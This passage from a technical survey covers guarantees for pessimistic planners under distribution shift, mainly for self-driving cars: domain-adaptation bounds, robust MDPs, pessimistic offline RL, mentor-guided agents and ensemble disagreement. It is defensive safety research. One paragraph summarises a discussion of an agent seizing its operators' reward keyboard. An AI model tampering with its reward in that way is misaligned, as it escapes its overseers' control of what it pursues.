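The argument fails if something rules out one of the worlds, such as an engineer's knowledge that this road always erodes from the right. It also fails if some plan is safe in both worlds, such as stopping short of the water when nothing is close behind. This is why self-induced shift is easier to deal with. The training data already include the outcome of the familiar plan, so that plan has the same outcome in every world that fits the data.

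### The same result in learning theory

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar result for programs that learn to sort cases into two classes. The learner gets labelled examples from a source distribution (the training conditions) and unlabelled examples from a target distribution (the new conditions). A driving system, for example, would get recordings of familiar scenes with their outcomes, and pictures of unfamiliar scenes without outcomes.

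One of their constructions uses closely spaced points on a line. The training examples all lie on odd-numbered points and are labeled 0, while the new cases all lie on even-numbered points. One candidate rule labels every even point 0, and the other labels every even point 1. The learner sees the same data under both rules, so it makes the same predictions, and its two error rates add up to 1. Therefore, for any learner and any amount of data, at least one of the rules gives an error rate of at least one half, with probability at least one half over the samples the learner draws.

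In this construction the two distributions look almost the same, because any interval of the line contains nearly equal shares of both. The construction also satisfies *covariate shift*, the common assumption that the correct label for a given input never changes. In driving, this would mean the laws of physics are the same in the new scene. The assumption doesn't help here, because no point appears in both distributions.

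Other assumptions do suffice. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives a bound for every rule $h$ in a class $H$ of candidate rules:

$$\mathrm{Err}_T(h) \le \mathrm{Err}_S(h) + A + \lambda.$$

The first two terms are the error rates on the target and the source. $A$ measures how much the two input distributions differ, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error on the source and target that any single rule in $H$ achieves. With a source error of 1 percent, $A = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, the target error is at most 8 percent. Ben-David and colleagues showed that neither $A$ nor $\lambda$ can be dropped, even under covariate shift.

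If unfamiliar driving scenes lie in a region that the training data barely cover, $A$ can be close to 1, and the bound then allows any error. Engineers can estimate $A$ from unlabelled pictures, but they cannot estimate $\lambda$ without knowing how some plans turn out in those scenes.

Even substantial overlap between the distributions may not be enough. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) considered problems in which every input is at least half as likely in training as in the new conditions, and the learner knows a very simple class of rules that includes a perfect one for the new conditions. In the worst case, the number of examples needed still grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white pictures of eight by eight pixels, of which there are $2^{64}$, the lower bound is about 3.8 billion examples for an error rate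 of 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

These theorems are about the average error of a classifier, whereas a planner has to get one particular decision right. They also describe the worst case, and many real shifts are milder. A guarantee for a planner still needs a stated link between the old conditions and the new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point in a textbook remark: without such a link, a predictor can be perfect under the training conditions and arbitrary elsewhere.

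### What pessimism does guarantee

Suppose the required link is that the true model belongs to the model set. Write $q_*(y)$ for plan $y$'s true score, and $\hat y$ for the plan that the worst-case rule selects. Then

$$q_*(y) \ge \min_k q_k(y) \quad \text{for every plan } y,$$

$$\text{so}\quad q_*(\hat y) \ge \min_k q_k(\hat y) = \max_y \min_k q_k(y).$$

The first line holds because the true score is one of the scores being minimized over. The second line applies the first to the chosen plan. If a score is the chance of avoiding a collision and the chosen plan's worst-case score is 0.80, the plan's true chance of a collision is at most 20 percent.

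The proof also rules out the optimizer's curse. Its first line holds for all plans at once, so it holds for whichever plan the planner selects, no matter how many it searches.

The milder rules do not give this guarantee. In the three-plan example, slowing down had a conditional value at risk of 0.825, but if model 3 is the true one, the chance of no collision is 0.80.

Adding models makes the set more likely to contain the true one, but it can never raise the worst-case scores and may lower them. If the set contains every conceivable model, every plan scores zero, and the bound is valid but useless. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) notes that lowering the bound on failures to zero would require complete knowledge of how the system behaves, which is impossible in many settings.

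### When the truth is outside the set

The unfamiliar obstruction in the three-plan example might be a landslide that is still moving. A car that slows down would stay in the landslide's path and have only a 0.10 chance of avoiding a collision. None of the three models includes this possibility. The table adds illustrative true values for the other two plans.

| Plan | Worst of the three models | True chance of no collision | Worst case with the truth added |
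|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Swerve | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Slow down | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The worst-case planner slows down. The collision risk of slowing down appears to be at most 20 percent, but it is actually 90 percent. With these numbers, the best-case rule, which chose to go fast, would have done better than any of the pessimistic rules.

The bounds for going fast and swerving are still correct. Only the bound for the chosen plan fails, partly because of how the planner chose it. A planner that maximizes the worst-case score tends to pick plans that every model in its set scores too highly, so the optimizer's curse returns when the true model is outside the set.

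If the designers add the true model, the planner swerves. Its guaranteed chance of avoiding a collision is 0.60 and its real chance is 0.70, so the bound holds, but the risk of collision is still high. Suppose they also add a model in which swerving has only a 0.05 chance of success. Every plan's guaranteed chance is now 0.10 or less, which is too low to be useful.

### Pessimism over many steps

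A car makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects which situations it meets next. The standard mathematical description is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the planner is given the current state.

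A *robust* MDP replaces each set of probabilities with a range of possibilities. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out how to plan in one. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of probability distributions over next states that the designers consider possible after action $a$ in state $s$. The planner starts at the final step, where the value of each state is known, and works backwards:

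$$V_n(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[r(s,a,s') + V_{n+1}(s')\big].$$

For each action, the planner finds the worst distribution in the set, then it takes the action with the best worst-case result. Suppose the only reward is 1 for finishing the trip without a crash. If the sets contain the true probabilities, $V_0(s)$ is then a lower bound on the chance of finishing without a crash.

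Working backwards matters because a safe step can lead to a bad position. Suppose one action is certain to get the car through the next second, but after that its worst-case chance of finishing safely is at most 0.50. Another action has a worst-case chance of 0.90 of getting through that second and 0.95 of finishing safely afterwards, or 0.855 overall. The recursion takes the second action, while a planner that looked only one second ahead would take the first.

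Iyengar's recursion relies on an assumption called *rectangularity*. It treats the uncertainty as an opponent who picks the probabilities independently for every state, action and time. This often makes the planner too pessimistic. In Iyengar's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance that it is not red is 60 in 90, or 0.67, whatever the mixture. But if the number of blue balls may be anything from 15 to 45, the rectangular calculation gives a worst case of only 0.44, because the opponent can use 45 blue balls for the first announcement and 15 for the second.

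In the flood, the opponent could remove both lanes, because it picks the outcome of each action separately. Choosing a lane by coin toss would then have a worst-case value of zero, although it succeeds half the time in either of the two worlds. These errors make the bound lower than necessary, so it remains valid.

The extra pessimism is hard to avoid. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that only rectangular sets allow this step-by-step solution in general. One kind of rectangular set lets the opponent choose jointly for all the actions in a state, which would preserve the link between the two lanes. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, introduces decision processes with an example much like the flood, in which a single parameter determines which of two actions leads to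 the good state. With no restriction on the set, even computing the worst case of one fixed policy can be intractable.

A harder problem for unfamiliar scenes is where the sets come from. Iyengar builds them from counts of what followed each action in each state. Let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies. The set contains every distribution $p$ for which

$$D(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')} \le t,$$

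where $t$ depends on the desired confidence and shrinks as the number of observations grows. With 100 states, 1,000 observations and 95 percent confidence, $t$ is about 0.06. This construction assumes that the process which produced the data is still running unchanged. External shift violates exactly that assumption.

The formula also excludes any outcome that never followed the action in the data. For such an outcome, $\hat p(s')$ is zero, so any $p$ that gives it a positive probability makes the sum infinite and falls outside the set. In the short paper *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui describe another set, defined by swapping the two distributions in the formula. That set allows unseen outcomes a total probability of up to $1 - e^{-t}$, or about 6 percent for the same $t$. But an outcome must still be on the list of states,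 and a designer who never thought of printed walls will not have listed them.

Robust policies can greatly improve worst-case reward over their sets while giving up little reward under the estimated probabilities. Iyengar tested them on randomly generated problems of deciding when to stop a process. At 95 percent confidence, they gave up roughly 15 percent of the reward under the estimated probabilities, and their worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times that of ordinary policies. But this worst case covers only the probabilities in the set, so the result cannot show what happens if the true probabilities are outside it.

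### Five assumptions a guarantee needs

For a pessimistic planner in an unfamiliar scene, the conditional guarantee becomes a real one only if all of the following hold.

1. The truth lies in the model set. A slightly weaker condition is enough: some model in the set must rate the chosen plan no higher than the truth does. Familiar data cannot confirm even this. *Learning to Test* (2026), which is about detecting instability in physical systems, proves that two systems can match on all the recorded data while only one of them stays sound in new conditions. A test that raises a false alarm about the sound system at most 5 percent of the time will then catch the unsound one at most 5 percent of the time. Theorems about data coverage and trusted mentors replace this assumption with others that may be easier to meet.

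2. The score measures harm. The proof bounds whatever quantity the models score. For robust imitative planning that quantity is likeness to expert driving, so even a perfect model set would not bound the risk of a crash.

3. Some plan is acceptable under the whole set. The proof guarantees only the best available worst case, which may be terrible. Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control*, try to control a system safely from the first moment with a randomly initialised model. They state plainly that safety would be impossible to guarantee with no knowledge of the system at all. They therefore assume that a safe course exists, that the controller knows one safe first action, and that the safe courses are not confined to a single narrow path (the "tightrope assumption").

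4. Sensing and optimisation are accurate enough. If the car misjudges its own position, the bound applies to a situation it is not in. Brunke and colleagues leave this problem out of their review of safe learning by assuming direct, if noisy, measurements of the robot's state. Errors in the two halves of the search have different effects. A planner that misses the best plan merely ends up with a lower bound, which is still correct. A planner that misses the worst model reports a bound that is too high. If its worst-case scores may be too high by as much as 0.05, an apparent 0.80 guarantees only 0.75.

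5. A safe option remains at each later step. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 48 metres in 1.6 seconds, but needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A plan with no collision in its 1.6-second horizon can therefore end at a point from which a crash is unavoidable. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls a state "stuck" if it is not yet unsafe but offers no action that the safety check would accept. The chance of reaching one has no general bound, so the proof assumes that the system starts in a safe state and that the shielded controller never reaches a stuck one. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves safety at every step for a system whose dynamics are initially unknown, by carrying out only policies that are safe under its pessimistic estimate. That proof rests on five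 assumptions of its own, including one about how the system can move within its safe set. In driving, the usual candidate for a permanent safe option is a fallback manoeuvre.

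## What do the theorems about pessimistic agents promise?

A pessimistic planner's worst-case score is a valid bound if the true model is in the set it considers, but data from familiar situations cannot confirm that it is. Some theorems replace this assumption with a condition on the data, and apply to planners that penalise options more the rarer they are in that data. These theorems protect a planner that has a familiar option available. Other theorems also cover unfamiliar situations, where the agent can pass the hardest decisions to a mentor.

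### Learning from records alone

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed set of records, without trying anything out. It suits driving because recorded trips are plentiful and experiments on public roads are dangerous. But the learner cannot test an option that looks good, so a few lucky outcomes in the records can mislead it.

Suppose the records contain two ways of getting through a junction, and each attempt has a score between 0 and 1. Drivers tried option A 10,000 times and option B four times. A planner that trusts the averages picks B on the strength of four attempts. A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of attempts $n$ grows, such as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and picks A:

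| Option | Attempts | Average score | Penalty | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| B | 4 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A short proof shows what this achieves. Write $\hat\mu(a)$ for the recorded average of option $a$, $\mu(a)$ for its true average and $\Gamma(a)$ for its penalty. Suppose every penalty is at least as large as the error in the corresponding average, so that $|\hat\mu(a) - \mu(a)| \le \Gamma(a)$ for all options. If $\hat a$ has the highest penalised score, then for any other option $a$

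$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a) - \Gamma(a) \;\ge\; \mu(a) - 2\Gamma(a).$$

The planner therefore loses at most $2\Gamma(a)$ by not choosing $a$. This bound does not include the penalty of the chosen option, so a poorly tested option can no longer be chosen just because of a lucky estimate. The planner loses at most 0.02 compared with always choosing A, but the bound compared with always choosing B is 1.0, which rules out nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. If B really averages 0.95, the planner loses 0.15 at every junction, which the theorem allows.

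The penalties must also be large enough to cover the errors in the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ covers the error in one option's score with at least 73 percent probability, by a standard inequality. To cover both options at once with 95 percent probability, the penalty must rise to about $1.48/\sqrt{n}$. The penalised scores are then 0.785 and 0.21, and the planner still picks A.

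### From one decision to a whole trip

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this idea to Markov decision processes. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last of $H$ steps. For every state $s$ and action $a$ it estimates from the records the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Call this estimate $\hat B_h(s,a)$. The method then computes

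$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat B_h(s,a) - \Gamma_h(s,a),$$

replaces any negative result with zero, caps the result at the highest reward still obtainable, and picks the action with the highest score. The penalty $\Gamma_h$ must satisfy one condition: with probability at least $1-\xi$, it exceeds the estimation error for all states, actions and steps at once. Whenever it does, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

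$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $V$ is a policy's expected total reward. The right-hand side adds up the penalties that the comparison policy $\pi^*$ would meet on its own path. Jin and colleagues state the bound for the best possible policy, but the derivation works for any comparison policy, including that of the drivers who produced the records.

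The proof splits the loss into three parts. The most troublesome is the optimizer's curse, which arises because the learner uses the same records to estimate values and to choose a policy. The penalty removes this part. The second part depends on how little information the records contain about the comparison policy's path, and the penalty does not remove it. The third comes from an imperfect search for the best action and is zero when the search is exact.

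If the states are few enough to count and the outcomes are not random, the penalty at each step of the path is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times that state and action appear in the records. Gaps in the records off the path make no difference. Earlier theorems usually required much broader coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) distinguishes all-policy coverage, where the data must cover every policy the learner might consider, from single-policy coverage, where the data must cover only one. Pessimism makes single-policy coverage sufficient. When the records cover the comparison path well, Jin and colleagues' bound shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded trips, so four times as many trips roughly halve it. The bound also grows with the square of the number of steps.

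Real driving has too many states to count. Jin and colleagues therefore also treat the case in which a list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, describes each state and action, and in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The penalty is then

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = b\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\,\phi(s,a)},$$

where the matrix $\Lambda_h$ summarises the features in the records and $b$ is a scaling factor. The penalty is small when the records contain many cases with similar features. A car that has never taken a bend at 45 km/h might get a small penalty for doing so, because the records contain many cases at 40 and 50. This is how a coverage theorem can rank untested actions, but it depends on the linear formula holding for them. Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty is large enough for linear problems and for a more flexible class known as kernel models.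 For the deep networks that drive cars, nobody has a comparable proof, and engineers substitute measures such as ensemble disagreement.

Testing the learned policy on the records before letting it drive may not avoid the problem. The simplest method reweights each recorded trip by how much more likely the learned policy would have been to make the same choices. Jiang and Xie explain why this fails over long sequences. If the recorded drivers chose between two actions by coin toss and the learned policy always picks the same one, the weight doubles at every step. After 16 steps, the horizon of the SAFER planner, the number of trips needed can grow by a factor of $2^{16}$, or 65,536. If the learned policy takes an action that no recorded driver took, the weight is infinite.

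Methods that estimate the value of each state avoid this explosion, but Jiang and Xie note that it is often not enough for the set of candidate value functions to contain the correct one. This makes the problem harder than ordinary prediction, where including the correct candidate is usually enough.

### When one option is familiar, and when none is

The theorem handles self-induced shift well. In the earlier example, a car that has learned to copy an expert drifts towards the kerb. The data contain thousands of records of driving in the middle of the lane and almost none of driving close to the kerb, so the penalty steers the planner back to the middle. If the comparison policy is the expert's own driving, the bound is a sum along the path where the records lie, so it is small.

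This guarantee is about average performance relative to the expert's. If the expert crashes once in a thousand trips, the learned policy may crash slightly more often, or it may do better. Jin and colleagues point out that many bad choices in the records do not hold the learner back, as long as there are also enough good ones.

In the flood example, neither lane has any records, so the planner estimates the value of each as zero. It subtracts the penalty, replaces the negative results with zero, and picks a lane arbitrarily because the two are tied. The bound still holds, but it allows the planner to lose everything. A better algorithm would not help much, because Jin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which its expected loss is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best path. Their own method matches this limit up to factors that depend on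 the number of features and steps.

A tie between untested options at least shows that the planner has no relevant data. The theorem also assumes that the records come from the same environment in which the policy will act, and the planner may be unable to detect when this assumption is false. Suppose the records contain 10,000 stops on damp asphalt, with an average score of 0.80, and the car now approaches black ice that looks like damp asphalt. Braking gets a penalised score of 0.79. If its true average on ice is 0.20, the bound is too high by 0.59, and nothing in the records indicates the error. More records from damp asphalt would shrink the penalty without correcting the error.

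### Staging failures to widen the coverage

A penalty for unfamiliar options keeps the planner close to its data. The alternative is to collect data on those options, including ones that end in crashes, which are rare in recordings of competent drivers. Qu and colleagues did this for SAFER, whose planner subtracts a predicted collision risk from each plan's return.

The failures were staged in the CARLA simulator. Thirteen partly trained drivers, with random noise added to their controls, produced crashes typical of poor driving. An expert driver also drove with noise and with scripted mistakes, such as staying on the throttle when it should brake for a hazard. The script allowed this mistake only when the expert could still stop in time. At every moment the system recorded what the expert would have done. The resulting 22 million steps include 30,566 collisions. They also include the comparison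 a planner most needs, between braking and not braking for a hazard. When the expert would have braked for a hazard, drivers who braked collided about half as often over the next 1.6 seconds as drivers who did not.

A risk predictor trained on such data may still treat braking as a cause of crashes, because drivers brake hard when they are in danger and so the two occur together. Qu and colleagues added a training term that penalises the predictor whenever it rates a plan as riskier after extra braking.

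They then tested several versions on 76 simulated routes, with three runs per route. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, and the best possible score is 1. The last two columns give collisions per 100 kilometres.

| Version | Driving score | Routes completed without a collision | With vehicles | With pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert, no planning | 0.65 | 39% | 27.9 | 19.5 |
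| Planning without a risk penalty | 0.62 | 38% | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| Planning with the risk penalty | 0.70 | 50% | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Plus learning from its own driving | 0.77 | 57% | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| Plus more staged data on pedestrians | 0.80 | 62% | 16.0 | 5.5 |

Planning alone did not help, as the optimizer's curse would suggest. The risk penalty cut collisions with pedestrians by more than a third. Adding another million steps of the planner's own driving reduced collisions of every kind. Pedestrians had been involved in only 2,896 of the 21,287 collisions the researchers analysed. The researchers then added data on pedestrians, and collisions with both vehicles and pedestrians fell again.

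However, the planner gained from its own driving only in the towns where it had practised, because practice reduced the errors it met there. In the two towns that supplied no training data, the driving score did not change.

The data may matter more than the planner. DreamerV3, an established method that trains a policy inside a world model, scored 0.82 on the same routes after training on SAFER's data, and hit pedestrians only 1.1 times per 100 kilometres. But the data alone do not explain the results, since TD-MPC2, another method trained on the same data, scored 0.43. In a second simulator, MetaDrive, SAFER earned the highest reward but crashed in 31.4 percent of the deliberately dangerous scenarios, compared with 25.1 percent for the safest method.

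SAFER's risk predictor also did far worse on the finished system's own crashes than on crashes from its training data. When Qu and colleagues replayed recorded collisions from the training data, the predictor put the chance of a crash above 50 percent in at least 95 percent of cases during the last second. In 68 collisions that the finished system had while driving itself, the predictor put the chance above 50 percent in only about one in twenty cases during the last 1.6 seconds, and its median prediction stayed below 2 percent. Replaying training data makes the first test easier, but selection probably explains much of the gap. The planner avoids plans that the predictor rates as risky, so the remaining crashes come mostly from plans that the predictor wrongly rates as safe.

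Staging failures can turn an untested option into a tested one, which lets the coverage theorem give a useful guarantee for that scene. But a team can only stage failures it thinks of in advance. If it stages late braking and crossing pedestrians, it still has no data on a wall with a picture of a road on it.

### An agent that can ask a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved a safety result for failures the designers have not specified. Their agent is a mathematical idealisation with unlimited computing power. It starts with a vast list of world models and gives each a *prior weight*, the probability it assigns to that model before seeing any data. A model's predictions may depend on the entire history of actions and observations, so the theory covers worlds that never return to the same state and worlds whose rules change over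 time.

After each observation, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which favours the models that assigned the observation a high probability. It then adds models to a set, from the highest weight down, until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share $\beta$, and picks the policy with the best worst case over this set. Suppose five models have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. With $\beta = 0.8$ the set contains the top two, and with $\beta = 0.98$ it contains the top four. Raising $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic, because it then considers the worst case over a set that includes less likely models.

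Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when every plan available to the agent has a worst-case value of zero.

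Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses with equal probability between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5, for an average of 0.75. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

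### How the safety proof works

Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as driving into floodwater. The proof uses a modified copy of the true world that behaves identically until $E$ happens, after which the reward is always zero. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards stay above some small positive number, so zero is worse than any reward the agent has received.

As long as $E$ has not happened, the true world and its copy make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weight. If the copy starts with a millionth of the true world's weight, it keeps that ratio. The flood example used two worlds with the same past to show that no planner can tell which one it is in. Here the same ambiguity protects the agent, because the data can never eliminate the model in which the untried action is a disaster.

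Both weights could still shrink together if misleading observations favoured some false model. By a theorem about fair games, the probability that the true world's weight ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. So with at least 99 percent probability, the copy always keeps more than a hundredth of its prior weight. If the models left out of the agent's set have less total weight than that, the copy must be in the set. Any plan that begins by causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any other plan with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, the mentor decides.

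Write $w_E$ for the prior weight of the copy. The probability that the agent itself is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

If $w_E$ is one in a million and the designers will accept a failure probability of 1 percent, they need $1-\beta = 10^{-8}$. The agent can then ignore only the least likely models, whose combined weight is less than a hundred-millionth of the total. An ensemble of five or ten networks falls far short of this. Its members all fit the same data, and nothing in training leads any of them to predict disaster after an untried action.

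A weight of one in a million is also generous. Theorists often halve a model's prior weight for every bit needed to write it down, which would start a true model of 1,000 bits at about $10^{-301}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and then using the updated weights as the prior. This would raise the true world's weight, but it could not raise the ratio of the copy's weight to the true world's. If describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits, the copy stays at about a millionth of the true world's weight, however long the mentor drives.

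### What the theorem assumes

The true world must be on the list of models. For the idealised agent this is a mild assumption, because the list can include every world a computer program could simulate. The list must also contain the doctored copies, so a program must be able to recognise $E$ within the time limits that define the list. But the designers do not have to know what $E$ is or how to describe it. A car's computer could hold only a tiny part of such a list, and the true world would almost certainly not be in that part.

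The computation is also infeasible. Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm examines every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a horizon. Even with only two of each, there are eight combinations per step. If future rewards are discounted by 1 percent per step and the agent may misjudge values by 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are more than $10^{414}$ sequences. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is tractable only with very simple lists of models, and present it as an inspiration for practical approximations. A proof for the ideal agent does not necessarily hold for an approximation, because leaving out the doctored copies removes the reason for caution.

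The mentor must be trustworthy and available in time. The theorem places no limit on what the mentor does, so the agent's guarantee still holds even if the mentor would drive into the floodwater and sink the car. The theory also assumes that nothing changes until the mentor answers. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in the two seconds a passenger takes to look up. AdaRIP, which also asks an expert for help, avoided this problem only because its expert was a program.

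Even with a fast mentor, the agent could make many requests. Every trip includes things that have never happened before, nearly all of them harmless, and the agent can't tell in advance which ones are. Each time the mentor does something new and the reward continues, the agent can rule out the copy in which it was fatal. The probability of asking eventually falls to zero, but the proof doesn't show how quickly or limit the number of requests. Cohen and Hutter note that comparable finite bounds on performance are impossible in fully general environments, because a single mistake may lead to an inescapable trap.

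The theorem protects only against first occurrences. Once $E$ has happened, whether the mentor or bad luck caused it, the agent has seen that the reward did not stop, which rules out the copy. After that, the agent avoids $E$ only if the reward it received was low. Staging failures can therefore remove this protection. An agent that had observed SAFER's 30,566 collisions would have a precedent for collisions in general, and would be protected only against more specific events, such as a first collision with a tram.

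The theorem also restricts what counts as an event: the history so far and the action the agent is about to take must determine whether $E$ happens at a given moment. Driving into floodwater meets this condition, but falling into a hidden hole doesn't until the car is already falling, because nothing beforehand reveals where the hole is. At that point every action counts as part of the event, all worst-case values are zero, and the agent calls the mentor. The theorem formally holds, but the call comes too late. To be usefully protected, the agent has to avoid the earlier event of entering the water, which it also does if the corresponding copy has enough weight.

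Finally, the agent maximises a reward signal, which may not measure what its designers care about. Cohen and Hutter discuss an agent whose operators type in its reward on a keyboard. Its observations fit a model in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction as well as they fit one in which reward is whatever someone types. Under the second model, seizing the keyboard would earn high reward. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would keep both models in its set and reject this plan, because it scores badly under the first. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and do not consider the matter settled.

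### Later work on pessimism and imitation

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) moved the pessimism from the agent to a separate safety filter that checks each proposed action. The filter looks for plausible hypotheses under which the action is dangerous, and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm. If the bound is too high, it rejects the action.

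The argument about the true world's weight shows why such a bound can hold. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a million, then with 99 percent probability its weight always stays above $10^{-8}$. The highest probability of harm under any hypothesis above that level is then at least as high as the true probability of harm. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, the filter needs a definition of harm. It also has no mentor, so whoever builds it must supply a safe fallback for when it rejects every action. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn these theorems into a working filter.

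An easier way to restrain an agent is to train a model to imitate a trusted person, then let the agent seek reward only while its behaviour stays statistically close to the imitation. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when the imitation comes from Bayesian prediction. In a situation the person has never faced, the person's behaviour is uncertain, so the predictor spreads its probability over many behaviours. Some of these are simple strategies that earn a high reward but that the person would never choose. The agent can adopt one of them and still count as close to the imitation, so the restraint is weakest in unfamiliar situations.

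They propose applying pessimism to the model of the person as well. The imitator considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking for help. Robust imitative planning also takes the lowest score over several models of an expert, but it must follow some path even when every path scores badly. The cautious imitator can hand the decision to a person if the person can answer before the car reaches the water.

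## Do learned models disagree when they are wrong?

The idealised agent scores a plan by its worst case across a vast list of possible worlds, but a practical planner usually takes the lowest score from an ensemble of five or ten networks. If all the networks overrate a dangerous plan by a similar amount, the lowest score is nearly as wrong as the average. This kind of pessimism therefore helps only if the networks disagree about the plans they misjudge.

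### What the networks share

Suppose network $k$ scores a plan as $q_k = q_* + b + e_k$, where $q_*$ is the true score, $b$ is the error all the networks share, and $e_k$ is the network's own error. The spread of the scores depends only on $e_k$. For example, let the true chance of avoiding a collision be 0.50, the shared error 0.30, and the standard deviation of the individual errors 0.05. If the individual errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of five scores averages 0.74, and the lowest of 100 still averages 0.67.

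The networks in an ensemble usually differ only in their random starting weights and, often, their samples of the data. If the data doesn't cover a situation, none of the networks has learned from it, and nothing in training pushes them to make different predictions there. Many world models also use a single *encoder*, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers. If the encoder drops a detail, no network in the ensemble can react to it.

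Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, describe a further limit. For $M$ networks that output probabilities, a common measure of disagreement is

$$I = H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(q_m),$$

where $\bar q$ is the average prediction and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a prediction is. This quantity cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 1.61 for five networks. Once five networks contradict one another completely, an even stranger scene cannot raise it. If all five are confidently wrong in the same way, it is zero.

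### How training can erase disagreement or create it

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues that disagreement can reflect the training settings instead of what the networks do not know. Its example resembles a small version of the flood. A hidden coin has landed heads or tails. In familiar situations, each outcome is a separate coin toss, unrelated to the hidden coin. In the unfamiliar situation, the outcome is whatever the hidden coin shows. No amount of data from familiar situations helps predict that outcome, but one observation of the unfamiliar situation settles it.

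Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would remove. Here the standard measure counts all the uncertainty about the hidden coin as epistemic, even though more data of the same kind would remove none of it.

Suppose engineers train an ensemble on many such problems, each with a new hidden coin. The best prediction for the unfamiliar outcome is 50-50, and every network makes that prediction after thorough training. The networks then agree, although the coin is as unknown as before. Young tested a version in which the outcome matches the coin 90 percent of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout, in the same units as above. Ensembles of eight small networks had a measured disagreement of 0.231 after brief training and 0.00035 after training 3,000 times as long.

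A pessimistic planner scores a plan by the lowest chance of success that any of its networks predicts. If different networks represented the two possible states of the coin, some would give a plan a 0.9 chance of success and others 0.1, so its score would be 0.1. After thorough training, every network predicts the average of the two, so the plan scores 0.5.

An ensemble trained once on a fixed set of recordings, such as RIP's, has a different problem. The data leave some combinations of its weights undetermined, and those keep their random starting values. Suppose a simple linear model predicts stopping distance from speed and wetness, and all the data come from dry roads. Training never changes the weight on wetness, so the networks agree on dry roads and disagree on wet ones. For linear models with more weights than data points, Young shows that the variance of the predictions for a new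 case $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\|P_N x\|^2,$$

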